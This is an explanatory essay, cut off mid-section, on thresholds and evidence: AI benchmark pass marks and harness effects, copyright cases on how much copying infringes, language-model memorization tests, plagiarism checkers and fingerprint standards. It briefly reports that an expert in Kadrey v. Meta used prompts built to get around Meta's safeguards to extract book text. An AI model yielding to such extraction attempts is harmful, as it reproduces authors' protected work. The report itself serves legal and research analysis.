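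*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models in November. None met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra's average grade was 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2's, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A manager who wants to hand over a whole task needs to know whether any model met the employee standard, and none did. Someone who will correct the work afterwards can use the average grades, because a better draft takes less time to fix.

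All-or-nothing scoring explains how both results can hold. Suppose a task has ten requirements, each met independently. A model that meets each requirement 65% of the time would meet all ten 1.3% of the time, and a model that meets each 82% of the time would meet all ten about 14% of the time. On a small number of tasks, both could easily score zero. If the second model improved to 95% per requirement, it would pass 60% of tasks, so a pass rate can rise quickly from zero.

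The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to complete. An agent passes if its work is at least as good as the professional's on the same project. The best agent initially passed 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

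A model can score well below 100% on this index and still be as good as a professional. If two equally skilled professionals did every project and no two results were equally good, each would match or beat the other only half of the time. With ties, both would score somewhat higher. To measure human performance on the index, the evaluator would have to give the same projects to a second group of professionals. A result slightly worse than the professional's also fails, just as an empty file does, so the index can't show how much work a client would have to do to finish a failed project.

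### The same model at 100% and 70%

The test setup can decide whether a model passes, even when the tasks and the pass mark stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can explore and solve unfamiliar environments. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. At a pass mark of 80%, it would count as having the capability only with the adapted setup. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, so which model ranks higher also depends on which GPT-6.2 Astra score is used.

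OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the previous version, gives a score of 99.9%, achieved with such an adaptation. According to the software company MindStudio, the adapted setup preserved the model's reasoning between steps. MindStudio considers this arguably realistic if OpenAI's products normally work that way, but objects that OpenAI's chart compared the result with scores that older models had achieved under less favourable conditions.

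The right setup depends on the purpose of the test. To compare models, an evaluator can give them all the same setup, or give each one its best setup and the same amount of preparation. To find out what a customer will get, the evaluator should copy the product the customer will use. To find out whether a model could do something dangerous, the evaluator should use the strongest available setup, because an attacker can build an adapter too.

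## How courts decide how much copying counts

Judges in copyright cases decide case by case whether someone copied a work and whether they copied enough to break the law. US courts treat these questions separately because evidence that answers one may not help answer the other. Unlike an evaluator, who can fix a pass mark before a test, judges have no set number of copied words to use as a cutoff.

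### Did someone copy, and did they take enough?

Direct evidence of copying is rare, so the person suing usually shows that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are too alike for coincidence. At this stage, any similarity can serve as evidence, even a shared mistake. If the court finds copying, it then asks whether the defendant took enough of the work's protected expression, meaning the author's own wording and creative choices. Lawyers call this second test substantial similarity.

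The answers can differ, as they did in a dispute over telephone directories. The publisher Feist copied listings from Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, and 1,309 entries in Feist's directory were identical to Rural's. Four of them named people Rural had invented to catch copiers, which proved that Feist had copied. But the US Supreme Court ruled for Feist in 1991, because names and telephone numbers are facts and listing them alphabetically takes no creativity. *On Memorization*, by Authors Alliance, quotes the rule from this case, which is that the plaintiff must prove ownership of a valid copyright and copying of the work's original elements.

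When evidence that the defendant had access to the original work is weak, courts require stronger similarity. In *Selle v. Gibb* (1984), a songwriter accused the Bee Gees of copying his tune. The appeals court looked for similarities that could result only from copying, not from coincidence, independent creation or a common source. In a memorization test, matched controls likewise help rule out explanations other than copying.

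For decades, the federal appeals court that covers California required plaintiffs to show less similarity if they had strong evidence that the defendant had access to their work. It abandoned this rule in 2020, in a case about Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven", because access helps to show that someone copied but not how much they took. Similarly, if a developer admits training a language model on a novel, a fairly short match becomes better evidence that the model learned it from the novel, but the admission doesn't change how much of the novel the match contains.

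### What judges leave out of the comparison

Before comparing two works, US courts set aside the parts that copyright doesn't protect, such as facts, ideas and the standard elements of a genre. Suppose a chatbot's output shares 60 words with a cookbook, of which 35 list ingredients, 10 are stock instructions such as "preheat the oven", and 15 describe the author's childhood kitchen. A matching program would count all 60 words, but a court would compare only about 15, the ones describing the kitchen.

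The result of this filtering can change over time. Haviv and colleagues note that wording can lose protection when an industry adopts it as a standard, while a fictional character can gain protection as its author develops it. Courts therefore filter as of the date of the alleged infringement. A score for how closely two texts match doesn't account for that date, so the same score could count in one year and not in another.

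How close a copy has to be to infringe depends on how much of the original work is protected expression. An ordinary product photograph has thin protection, which covers exact duplication but not someone else's photograph of the same product. A novel has thick protection, which can extend to its characters and plot structure. An exact-match test suits thin protection fairly well but can miss infringement of a novel altogether. For example, it would miss GPT-4.1's retelling of the opening of *A Game of Thrones*.

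Courts also disregard trivial copying, though they disagree about whether this applies to sound recordings. In 2016, the same California appeals court ruled that the copying of a 0.23-second horn sound for Madonna's "Vogue" was trivial because an average listener wouldn't recognize where it came from. Another federal appeals court had ruled in 2005 that any unlicensed sampling of a sound recording infringes.

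### Three hundred words of a memoir

The best-known US case on small amounts of copied text is *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985). Former president Gerald Ford had written a memoir, and *Time* magazine had agreed to pay $25,000 to print excerpts before publication. *The Nation* magazine obtained the unpublished manuscript and printed an article of about 2,250 words, about 300 of them Ford's own. *Time* cancelled its excerpt and refused to pay the remaining $12,500.

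Ford's manuscript was about 200,000 words long, and *The Nation* quoted 0.15% of it. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce more than twice that share of *Sandman Slim*, 0.38%, and nobody would call that book memorized based on that figure. But *The Nation*'s quotations came from the chapters in which Ford explained why he had pardoned Richard Nixon, and they made up about 13% of the article.

*The Nation* relied on fair use, the US rule that allows some unlicensed copying for purposes such as news reporting and research. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied and how important that part was, and the effect on the market. The Supreme Court ruled against the magazine. It accepted that 300 words were a tiny part of the memoir, but agreed with the trial judge that they were "essentially the heart of the book". It also gave weight to the fact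 that the manuscript was unpublished and to the lost sale to *Time*. The case therefore doesn't set a general limit of 300 words, or 0.15%.

A much larger share can be acceptable if it doesn't replace the book. Google scanned millions of books and let people search them, showing a few lines around each result. In 2015, a federal appeals court found this to be fair use, noting that even a determined searcher could collect only scattered fragments totaling no more than 16% of a book. Pooled coverage is the same for 16% in fragments as for 16% in complete chapters, although only the chapters could save someone from buying the book.

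These cases help explain why courts refuse to set a word count. Fifty words may be most of a poem, an unimportant part of a novel or a list of unprotected facts. A 50-word limit would also let anyone copy the best 49 words of any work. The US Copyright Office therefore tells the public that no number of words is always safe to use. But without a fixed limit, publishers and developers can't be sure in advance how a court will decide.

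### Eleven words, and 160 characters

European courts also look for the author's creativity, but the leading case is about a much shorter text. Infopaq, a Danish company, monitored newspapers for its clients. Its software scanned each article, found a search term and stored the term with five words on either side. One example in the judgment, translated into English, is "a forthcoming sale of the telecommunications group TDC which is expected to be bought".

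In a 2009 case involving the company Infopaq, the EU's Court of Justice held that storing 11 words from an article can be a partial reproduction if those words express the author's own intellectual creation. Authors can meet this test through their choice, order and combination of words, but not through single words. The judges left it to the Danish courts to decide whether Infopaq's extracts met it. They also noted that searching one article for several terms could produce several extracts, which together might reconstruct long passages. The number 11 came from Infopaq's software, so the ruling doesn't set a minimum of 11 words or automatically protect every 11-word sequence.

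Germany does have a number, in a 2021 law on platforms where users upload content, such as YouTube. These platforms have to block uploads of works that rightsholders have identified, and automatic filters can't tell a lawful quotation from a pirated copy. The law therefore presumes that an upload is lawful if it meets all of these conditions:

- it uses no more than 160 characters of a text;
- it contains less than half of that text;
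- it combines the text with other content;
- it earns no money, or only an insignificant amount.

The platform must let such uploads through at first, but the rightsholder can challenge them. Copying 120 characters of a 200-character poem falls outside the presumption because it is more than half. Longer quotations can be lawful under other rules, such as those for criticism and parody. The presumption doesn't apply to a company that trains a model or to the output of its chatbot. Researchers who use 160 characters as a minimum for memorization are therefore using a number that lawmakers chose to limit wrongful blocking of uploads.

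### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Its testers turned off web search and put questions such as "What is the chorus?" to GPT-4 and to custom agents based on GPT-4o, whose instructions described them as experts who knew all lyrics. Andres Guadamuz, a legal scholar who analysed the judgment on his blog TechnoLlama, reports that one output contained 25 consecutive words of the song "36 Grad" and another just over 70 words of "Über den Wolken". For some songs, the outputs contained as few as 15 words of the lyrics, along with invented text. SUISA, GEMA's Swiss counterpart, reports longer outputs in *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025), including the complete lyrics of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer".

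On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court found that the models had memorized the lyrics, and that both the memorization and the outputs infringed copyright. It compared the outputs with the originals and ruled out coincidence because of the length and complexity of the lyrics. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose how it had used them and what it had earned, and pay damages (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*).

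The argument that a match is not a coincidence is very strong for 70 words but much weaker for 15. Fifteen German words are roughly 20 tokens. If the model had a 60% chance of guessing each token, it would match all of them once in 27,000 attempts. At 90%, which is plausible for a chorus that repeats its lines, it would match them all 12% of the time. GEMA could have measured how often such matches happen by chance by asking the models the same questions about comparable songs released after their training. But OpenAI didn't dispute that the nine lyrics were in its training data, so the court already had the equivalent of proof of access.

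According to *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the court also held that invented additions didn't excuse OpenAI as long as the lyrics remained recognizable. A cutoff allowing at most five token edits would have excluded some of these outputs, since a single invented line can be longer than five tokens.

The court also set no minimum probability. For the court, it was enough that suitable tools could make the lyrics perceptible again with some probability. Read literally, this would cover a passage that a model produces once in 10^21 attempts. The court did not need to address such cases, because simple questions had been enough to produce the lyrics. The judges accepted that a user who provokes an output may be responsible for it, but they held OpenAI liable because the questions were so simple that its models had determined the content.

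Guadamuz agrees that the models reproduced parts of the lyrics, but calls the reproductions extremely limited and short. The Munich judges treated them as substantial, and he doubts that courts elsewhere would do the same. He also objects to how much the judges relied on memorization, because the law gives authors control over reproduction and does not mention memorization. *GEMA v. OpenAI*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Förster (2026), a law professor, notes that some German scholars support the finding that the model itself contains a reproduction.

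The same court heard a second GEMA case, against the music generator Suno. According to *GEMA vs. the AI Titans (Suno.ai & OpenAI)* (Henneberg, 2026), the judges at the hearing listened to six originals, each followed by Suno's version. On 31 July 2026, the court prohibited the copying of five musical works and the chorus of a sixth "in whole or in part", including for training in the United States (LG München I, 2026). The order does not specify a minimum number of notes or seconds.

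### Fifty words in California

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. In June 2025, the judge ruled that the training was fair use on the evidence before him. An expert had tried to make the models output the plaintiffs' books, using prompts designed to get around Meta's safeguards. No model produced more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books, according to the judgment as quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The judge concluded that people couldn't use Llama to read the books.

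Researchers would usually count a match of this size as successful extraction, since it reaches the conventional 50 tokens. The judge, however, considered the outputs as part of the effect on the market, and nobody would decide against buying a novel because a chatbot could quote two sentences of it.

His conclusion is also compatible with extensive memorization. One of the plaintiffs, Ta-Nehisi Coates, wrote *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and the calibrated test described earlier found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized passages covering 31% of it. Many of those passages may be practically impossible to extract. The 50-word maximum is also only the best result of one expert's method, and another method might extract more.

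In a later study, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models that reproduced long passages of some books. They suggest that such outputs could replace the originals and so weaken a fair use defence. Authors Alliance replies that a passage without the surrounding book doesn't compete with the book, as the court found for Google's search results. That is convincing for scattered phrases but not for *Coraline*, most of which the models reproduced in long runs. Even for that book, though, few readers would fine-tune a model and summarize the book in detail to avoid paying for it.

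The judge in *Kadrey* thought the authors might have won with another argument, that Meta's models would flood the market with similar books, but the authors had presented no evidence for it. Such books could compete with the originals without sharing a single sentence with them, so no measure of matching text would detect the harm.

### Is the model itself a copy?

A week before the Munich judgment, the High Court in London decided *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a case about an image generator. Getty, a photo agency, argued that the model was itself an infringing copy of its pictures. The judge disagreed because the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, had never contained a copy of any of the pictures. She accepted that such models can memorize pictures that occur many times in the training data, but Getty had not shown that this one had memorized any of the works in the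 case.

The judgment also relies on the difference in size between the training pictures and the model. The pictures took up about 220 terabytes and the model's weights only 3.44 gigabytes, a ratio of about 64,000 to 1. The weights were too small to store all the pictures, but 3.44 gigabytes is enough space for thousands of compressed photographs, so a court can't determine from size alone whether a model has stored a particular picture.

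Taylor Wessing attributes the different outcomes in London and Munich largely to the evidence, since only GEMA had outputs that closely matched its works. But the judges also described models differently. The London judge asked whether the weights store a copy, while the Munich judges said it did not matter whether the process is called storage or learning, as long as the lyrics can be reproduced from the model.

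Legal scholars disagree along similar lines. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and presented outputs that matched its articles for hundreds of words. OpenAI responded that the newspaper's prompts were a misuse of the product. The economist Tyler Cowen supported OpenAI by joking that if you measured a toothpick precisely enough and converted the digits into letters, you could find any newspaper article in it. Cooper and Grimmelmann reject the comparison. They argue that a prompt only brings out what training has already put into the model, so a matching output results from memorization rather than causing it, and they therefore regard the model itself as a copy.

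Control texts can test the toothpick argument. Someone could "find" tomorrow's newspaper in a toothpick as easily as today's, because all the information comes from the instructions for reading the toothpick. If a model continues old articles for hundreds of words but can't do the same with new ones, the information about the old articles must be in the model.

Haviv and colleagues accept that models contain such information but deny that this makes them copies. They compare extraction to recovering a deleted file from a hard drive with special tools and prior knowledge, and point out that researchers extracted *The Great Gatsby* by typing in passages from the book. Scientists can also partly reconstruct a picture from the brain activity of someone looking at it, and nobody concludes that the brain contains a copy in the legal sense. They also emphasize that the user chooses the prompt and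 starts the process. They propose that evaluators examine the outputs people are likely to get and compare the protected expression in those outputs with the original.

The brain comparison is a weak legal argument because a company can copy and sell a model's weights but not a person's brain. The point about prompts is stronger, because an evaluator who reports only that a passage is memorized leaves out how much of the book a user must already have to extract the passage and how many attempts it takes. Both could matter to a court that asks whether people can retrieve the work.

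### When a chatbot's answer replaces the article

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice concerns copying without memorization. Google's chatbot Gemini can retrieve news articles from the web and use them to write an answer. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google under an EU right for press publishers. That right doesn't cover single words or "very short extracts", but the directive that created it sets no numerical limit for "very short".

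On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, proposed a test for such answers. According to his *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a chatbot's answer may repeat the facts in an article, but it can infringe if it reuses the article's form of expression so recognizably that the user no longer needs to read the original. It can also infringe if the chatbot got around a paywall or another effective barrier to reach the article.

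A paraphrase isn't automatically safe under this test, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. A text-matching program could therefore report no overlap for an answer that infringes. But the answer in the publisher's only example probably doesn't infringe. A user had asked Gemini to summarize an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and Gemini described a 25-metre pool and critics' objections, neither of which was in the article.

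Under Szpunar's proposal, a single answer can violate the publisher's right to control reproduction, but the right to control public access to an article is generally at issue only if answers about it are "systematically" recognizable in this way. To test for this, an evaluator would have to ask about the same article many times and choose what share of recognizable answers counts as systematic, because the proposal gives no percentage.

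The opinion leaves the legal status of memorized text largely open. At the hearing, a judge asked Google whether it acknowledged the risk of memorization. Eunseo Hong of Courthouse News reports that Google's lawyer couldn't rule it out for statistical systems but said there was no evidence of it in this case. Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical, and he warns in the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on such matters are provisional. He does think EU law generally permits training on protected works under its text and data mining exception. The Munich court had held that this exception doesn't extend to memorized lyrics. The judges in Luxembourg have not yet ruled, and they don't have to follow his advice.

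### Similar numbers, different questions

Several of the numbers in these cases are close to the 50-token convention, but they answer different questions.

| Amount of text | Where it comes from | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens, about 37 words | Research convention | Is a match long enough to be evidence of memorization? |
| 11 words | *Infopaq* | Can so short an extract contain original expression? |
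| 160 characters, about 27 words | German platform law | Must a platform let an upload through at first? |
| About 15 to 70 words or more | *GEMA v. OpenAI* | Did the model memorize these lyrics, and do the outputs infringe? |
| At most 50 words | *Kadrey v. Meta* | Can people use the model to read the books? |
| About 300 words | *Harper & Row* | Did the quotations take an important part of the book? |

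The 25 words of "36 Grad" are probably fewer than 50 tokens, so most extraction studies would not have counted this output, which helped GEMA win. Those studies would count a 60-token copyright notice as extraction, but it would matter little in court. An 11-word extract can be original enough for copyright protection, but at about 15 tokens it is poor evidence of memorization.

A developer who wants to limit legal risk therefore can't treat every match shorter than 50 tokens as safe. A filter can flag outputs with short matches for review, but someone then has to consider what the matching words express and whether they could replace the original.

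### Getting a memorization test into evidence

In US federal courts, an expert may testify only if the judge finds the expert's method sufficiently reliable. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions for judges to consider:

- Can someone test the method, and has anyone done so?
- Have other specialists reviewed it?
- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Do standards control how people use it?
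- Do specialists in the field generally accept it?

Judges weigh the answers together, and the Supreme Court set no maximum error rate. Since December 2023, the written rule has stated that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the requirements. This standard determines only whether the jury hears the evidence, so jurors may still find an admitted method unconvincing.

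Counting matches of at least 50 tokens is a widely used method, but its error rate depends on the text, so an expert who uses it would have to measure that rate on matched controls. If the expert tried 500 prompts and presents the best three outputs, the controls need 500 prompts as well. Even then, the measured rate wouldn't strictly apply to a book that a plaintiff singled out.

German civil courts have no such list of questions. Judges weigh the evidence freely and have to be convinced, so the Munich court could infer memorization from a direct comparison without an error rate.

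A dispute over these requirements arose in 2026 in the Mosaic litigation, in which authors are suing over the training of MosaicML's language models. The legal news service Mealey's reported in *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026) that the defendants wanted to exclude one of the plaintiffs' witnesses, arguing that he had asked ChatGPT whether a model had memorized works and was merely repeating ChatGPT's answers. In August, Mealey's reported in *Authors* (2026), the plaintiffs replied that he was an expert in training and using language models, and that using one for his tests was no reason to exclude him. The judge had not yet ruled.

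Whether the objection is sound depends on what the witness asked ChatGPT to do. ChatGPT can't see another model's weights or probabilities, so its opinion about what that model has memorized is very weak evidence. But if ChatGPT only compares outputs with passages from the books, a person can check its work. The expert could mix in pairs from books the other model never saw, hide which are which, and count how often ChatGPT reports a match. The researchers who searched for rewritten benchmark questions checked their judging model in a similar way.

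Even a low error rate on that task would leave a gap in the authors' case. They say the model memorized their styles as well as their works, but copyright doesn't protect style. A judging program that recognizes an author's style could be accurate and still count outputs that contain no protected expression. For the program to help with the second of the two questions, the expert would have to instruct it to ignore similarities of style, facts and stock phrases, and measure its error rate on pairs that share only those.

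## How plagiarism checkers and forensic examiners set their standards

Plagiarism checkers search thousands of documents, so they need built-in cutoffs for what counts as a match, but a person decides whether a match is plagiarism. A court can compare two works without setting a number of words that must match. British police forces required a fixed number of matching points before a fingerprint could be used in court, until they dropped the rule in 2001.

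### Finding copied code

MOSS (Measure Of Software Similarity) is a service that has checked programming assignments for plagiarism since 1997. It stores a small set of numbers, called fingerprints, for each document and looks for documents that share some of them. In 2003, Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, in *Winnowing*, described how it selects them. The user chooses two cutoffs, a noise threshold *k* and a guarantee threshold *t*. The program ignores every match shorter than *k* characters and always finds a match of at least *t*. It works in these steps:

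1. Remove differences that shouldn't matter, such as spaces, punctuation and capital letters.
2. Convert every run of *k* characters into a number, called a hash. Identical runs get identical hashes.
3. Slide a window of *t* − *k* + 1 hashes along the document and keep the smallest hash in each window.
4. Report documents that have a kept hash in common.

The method works because a shared passage of *t* characters contains *t* − *k* + 1 runs of *k* characters, enough to fill a window. Both documents therefore contain the same window, so the program keeps the same hash for both.

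The paper's example is a line from a pop song, which becomes "adorunrunrunadorunrun" after the first step. If *k* is 5 and *t* is 8, the window holds four hashes. If another document contains the first eight characters, "adorunru", it shares four runs of five characters with the song, with the made-up hashes 77, 74, 42 and 17. The program keeps 17 for both documents and finds the match. If the other document contains only the first seven characters, it shares only 77, 74 and 42. Every window of the song that contains one of these also contains a smaller hash, so the program kept none of them and misses the match. Whether it finds a match of five to seven characters depends on the surrounding text.

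In a test on 500,000 web pages, the researchers set *k* to 50 characters and the window to 100, which makes *t* 149 characters. With spaces removed, 50 characters is about 11 words and 149 is about 32. The program kept only about 2% of the hashes. An older method, which keeps every hash divisible by 50, stored about as many but left one stretch of more than 29,900 characters without a fingerprint, so it would have missed any copying there.

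The two cutoffs need different justifications. Lowering *t* catches more short matches but takes more storage, so choosing it is mainly a trade-off between the two. *k* has to be large enough to exclude coincidental matches. Schleimer and colleagues chose it by trying several values on sample documents and looking at the matches. For each type of document, they found a value at which most matches seemed to be copying, while a slightly smaller one produced many obvious false positives. They call this a sharp threshold but say they ran no formal experiments, so the false-positive rate on either side of it is unknown.

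They also write that users have never reported a false positive, but they use the term only for two different runs that happen to get the same hash. Two students who both write the standard code for sorting a list would produce a genuine match without copying. Teachers can prevent some of these matches by submitting the code they handed out, which the program then ignores. MOSS lists the largest matches first and shows them side by side, and the teacher decides what they mean.

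### A percentage without a pass mark

Turnitin, a service that many universities use to check essays, reports a similarity score, which is the percentage of a paper that matches text in its database of web pages, publications and earlier student papers. The company says the service does not check for plagiarism and that there is no generally "acceptable" score, because the matches include correctly cited quotations, bibliographies and common phrases.

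Suppose a 2,000-word essay contains 300 words of properly marked quotation, a bibliography of 100 words, and 60 words copied without credit, 20 from each of three websites. If the checker matches all of these, the similarity score is 23%. If the teacher excludes quotations and the bibliography, the score drops to about 3%. Teachers can also exclude sources that match only a small part of the paper. Virginia Commonwealth University's guide *Interpreting a Similarity Report* gives the example of a 3% minimum, which removes sources that match only 1% or 2%. That setting excludes all three websites and lowers the score to zero, although the 60 copied words are the only plagiarism in the essay.

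Turnitin points out that the score also depends on which databases the teacher selects. A coloured icon is green for scores up to 24% and yellow from 25%, so the essay would be green at every setting that leaves a match. The University of Reading warns its staff that even a score of 1% could be plagiarism. In a 10,000-word dissertation, 1% is 100 words. Universities may still set their own maximum score, but Turnitin advises against requiring zero, because students could not then quote any sources.

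Turnitin's AI-writing indicator estimates how much of a paper a language model wrote. In 2024, the company replaced scores from 1% to 19% with an asterisk, because false positives are more common in that range. A score of zero still appears as zero. The asterisk is less misleading than rounding down to zero, because the teacher can see that the result is too uncertain to use. But a rise from 19% to 20% produces a number that a teacher may treat as an accusation. The teacher can't check that number against a source, as they could with a similarity score, because there is no original text.

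### How soon a string of words becomes unique

Forensic linguists study disputed texts for courts, including confessions and anonymous letters. Coulthard (2004), in *Author Identification, Idiolect and Linguistic Uniqueness*, argues that even a fairly short string of words can show that two texts are not independent. One of his examples comes from the appeal of Robert Brown, who claimed that police had made up the record of an interview with him. The record and his disputed statement shared the nine-word string "I asked her if I could carry her bags". Coulthard searched Google for the first two words and then added one word at a time:

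| Length of the string | Last word | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 2 words | asked | 2,170,000 |
| 3 words | her | 284,000 |
| 4 words | if | 86,000 |
| 5 words | I | 10,400 |
| 6 words | could | 7,770 |
| 7 words | carry | 7 |
| 8 words | her | 4 |
| 9 words | bags | 0 |

To convince the judges, Coulthard planned to show them a phrase that the presiding judge had used in another case, "For reasons we will give later in the day". Google found it seven times, always in reports of that one remark. Brown's barrister called the demonstration whimsical and left it out. The judges accepted Coulthard's other linguistic evidence, and Brown won.

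These counts are compatible with the false positives that short matches produce in tests of language models, because a search for one chosen string doesn't show how often two texts share *some* string of the same length. Two 100,000-word books have 10 billion pairs of starting positions. If each pair had a one-in-a-billion chance of starting the same seven words, the books would share about ten such strings by accident. Brown's two documents also described the same events, which makes shared wording more likely than it is between unrelated web pages.

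#### The same match as evidence for both sides

In another of Coulthard's cases, four men were convicted of the 1978 killing of Carl Bridgewater, a 13-year-old newspaper boy. The only evidence was a confession by one of them, Patrick Molloy, who later withdrew it. Police also produced the record of an interview that they said had taken place just before the confession. Molloy said the interview never happened and police had written the record afterwards from his confession. Every word of the confession also appeared in the interview record.

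At the trial, the defence argued that the matching text showed falsification, while the prosecution argued that Molloy had simply told the same story twice. Both sides accepted the amount of matching text, so the dispute depended on how often people repeat themselves in the same words. For a later case, the psychologist Brian Clifford tested how well people remember a 24-word utterance, and most could repeat no more than 30–40% of it word for word. The test doesn't quite match Molloy's situation, since he would have been repeating his own account, but it is closer than a count of web pages.

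Other evidence didn't depend on how much text matched. In the interview record, Molloy says that the men were shouting, and the officer asks, "Who said what?" The question fits the next answer, "I heard Jimmy say", better than it fits the previous one, as if someone had written it to fit an existing answer. In 1997, after document and handwriting experts found new evidence, the prosecution gave up the case before the appeal judges could hear the linguistic evidence.

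#### Shared vocabulary

Students who rewrite a source may leave no long matching strings. Coulthard describes three suspicious essays that shared 72 different content words in their first 500 words. Three independently written essays from the same class shared only 13, most of them central to the topic. In the opening of one suspicious essay, the longest string shared with the others was three words, so a five-word minimum would have found nothing there. The independent essays serve as control texts, although one group of three can't show how much the number of shared words varies.

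Words that appear only once in each text are especially good evidence of copying, because they are rarely essential to the topic. To check a story by an 11-year-old girl, Coulthard searched for three pairs of such words. One pair, "flashing" and "clear", gave more than half a million results. All three pairs together gave 360, and the first 13 were copies of a poem by W. H. Auden.

The FBI used the same idea in the case of the Unabomber, who sent bombs by post in the United States between 1978 and 1995. It compared his 35,000-word manifesto with a 300-word article found in the suspect's cabin and listed the words and phrases they shared. A linguist for the defence objected that 12 of these, such as "clearly" and "more or less", could occur in any argument. The FBI then searched the web and found about 3 million documents that contained at least one of the 12. Only 69 contained all 12, and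 all 69 were copies of the manifesto.

Coulthard considers this a massive rejection of the defence's argument, but the search was a poor control. A 35,000-word text contains far more phrases than an ordinary web page, and the FBI had chosen the phrases because both texts contained them. A better test would have been to take 300-word articles on the same subject by other people and count how many phrases each one shared with the manifesto.

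Coulthard knows of no errors in plagiarism cases, but he acknowledges that researchers still have to test how often relying on a single short string leads to a wrong conclusion, and agree on a number that would correspond to "beyond reasonable doubt". Johnson and Wright (2014), in *Identifying idiolect in forensic authorship attribution*, add that the underlying theory that every person has a distinct version of their language is difficult to confirm with data.

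### Sixteen points of a fingerprint

Fingerprint examiners compare points where a ridge of skin ends or splits. According to the Court of Appeal's *Smith, R. v (Rev 1)* (2011), examiners in England and Wales at first accepted 12 matching points as proof, London's Metropolitan Police raised the number to 16 in 1924, and 16 became the national standard in 1953. The standard was meant to be so high that nobody would challenge the evidence. The rule also required that there be no points of disagreement, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *A new print job*. Scotland adopted the rule too, and examiners could later present prints with fewer points in serious cases where the print was crucial.

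The government commissioned a review of the sixteen-point rule in the 1980s. In *Review of the Sixteen Points Fingerprint Standard in England and Wales*, Evett and Williams (1996) describe visiting fingerprint bureaus, studying the statistics and having experts from many bureaus examine ten sets of prints. They concluded that requiring a particular number of points made no sense and was not necessary for good work. They wanted better training and more open debate before the police dropped the rule, and argued that a national number would be unnecessary once people could be confident that every examiner was competent. The police replaced the rule with a non-numerical standard on 11 June 2001, according to Hansard's *Fingerprint Evidence*. An examiner now has to judge all the visible detail, and two qualified experts have to check the identification.

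Examiners don't agree on which points are in a print, which is one problem with counting them. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations*, gave 170 examiners 22 pairs of prints each and had them mark the features they saw. *Data on the interexaminer variation of minutia markup on latent fingerprints* reports that some examiners mark points far from those others mark. It also reports that about half of examiners identify a print when they find seven matching points on average, which is fewer than half of the 16 that the British rule required.

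A fixed number of matching points can't settle an identification when experts disagree about the count, as they did in the *Smith* case. Police found a mark in what looked like blood on a door handle in a murdered woman's house. In 2007, an examiner decided it had too little detail for a comparison. In 2008, after police had charged the woman's neighbour, he looked again with a new scanner and printer and found 12 points that matched the neighbour's finger. Two colleagues agreed, but an expert for the defence saw only two clear points. Twelve points would have satisfied the original rule but not the national standard of 1953. They would also satisfy the Czech rule, which *Surface characterization of curcumin-visualized latent fingerprints on metal surfaces* gives as at least ten.

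Without a fixed number, each examiner still has to decide when the evidence is sufficient. Examiners set this personal cutoff at different levels, and outsiders can't see it. Checks by colleagues help only if they are independent. In 2004, the FBI wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, as the source of a fingerprint connected with the Madrid train bombings. Cole (2005) recounts in *More Than Zero* that two other FBI examiners and an outside expert confirmed the match before the FBI withdrew it. The Spanish police had attributed the print to another man.

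At the time, the profession's rules in the United States banned examiners from calling a match probable, and some examiners told courts that their method had an error rate of zero. Cole argues that even an accurate overall error rate would mislead, because clear prints are easier to match than smudged ones. He proposes an error curve, which gives a rate for each level of difficulty. A memorization test needs something similar, since its false-positive rate changes with the length and predictability of the text.

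### Just below the cutoff

A fixed cutoff treats nearly identical evidence very differently. Under the British rule, examiners could present a print with 16 matching points as certain, but usually couldn't present one with 15 at all. Two separate prints with 15 points each would also have carried no weight, although together they might have been stronger evidence than one print with 16.

Cutoffs for memorization have the same effect. In Cooper and colleagues' 10-token Wikipedia test of OLMo 2 32B, a false-positive rate of 0.1% requires a probability cutoff of 95%. Greedy decoding reproduces every passage above that cutoff and some below it, so the passages fall into three groups. The last column shows the share of training passages in each group divided by the share of controls in that group.

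| Result for a 10-token passage | Training passages | Controls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the 0.1% cutoff | 1.16% | 0.10% | 11.6 |
| Below the cutoff, but reproduced by greedy decoding | 6.38% | 1.74% | 3.7 |
| Not reproduced by greedy decoding | 92.46% | 98.16% | 0.94 |

An evaluator who uses only the 0.1% cutoff labels both of the last two rows "no evidence of memorization". But results in the second row are 3.7 times as common among training passages as among controls, while those in the last row are slightly more common among controls. The ratio of 11.6 is also an average over all results above the cutoff, so a passage that barely clears the cutoff is probably weaker evidence than the average.

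### The likelihood ratio

The numbers in the last column are likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under two competing explanations:

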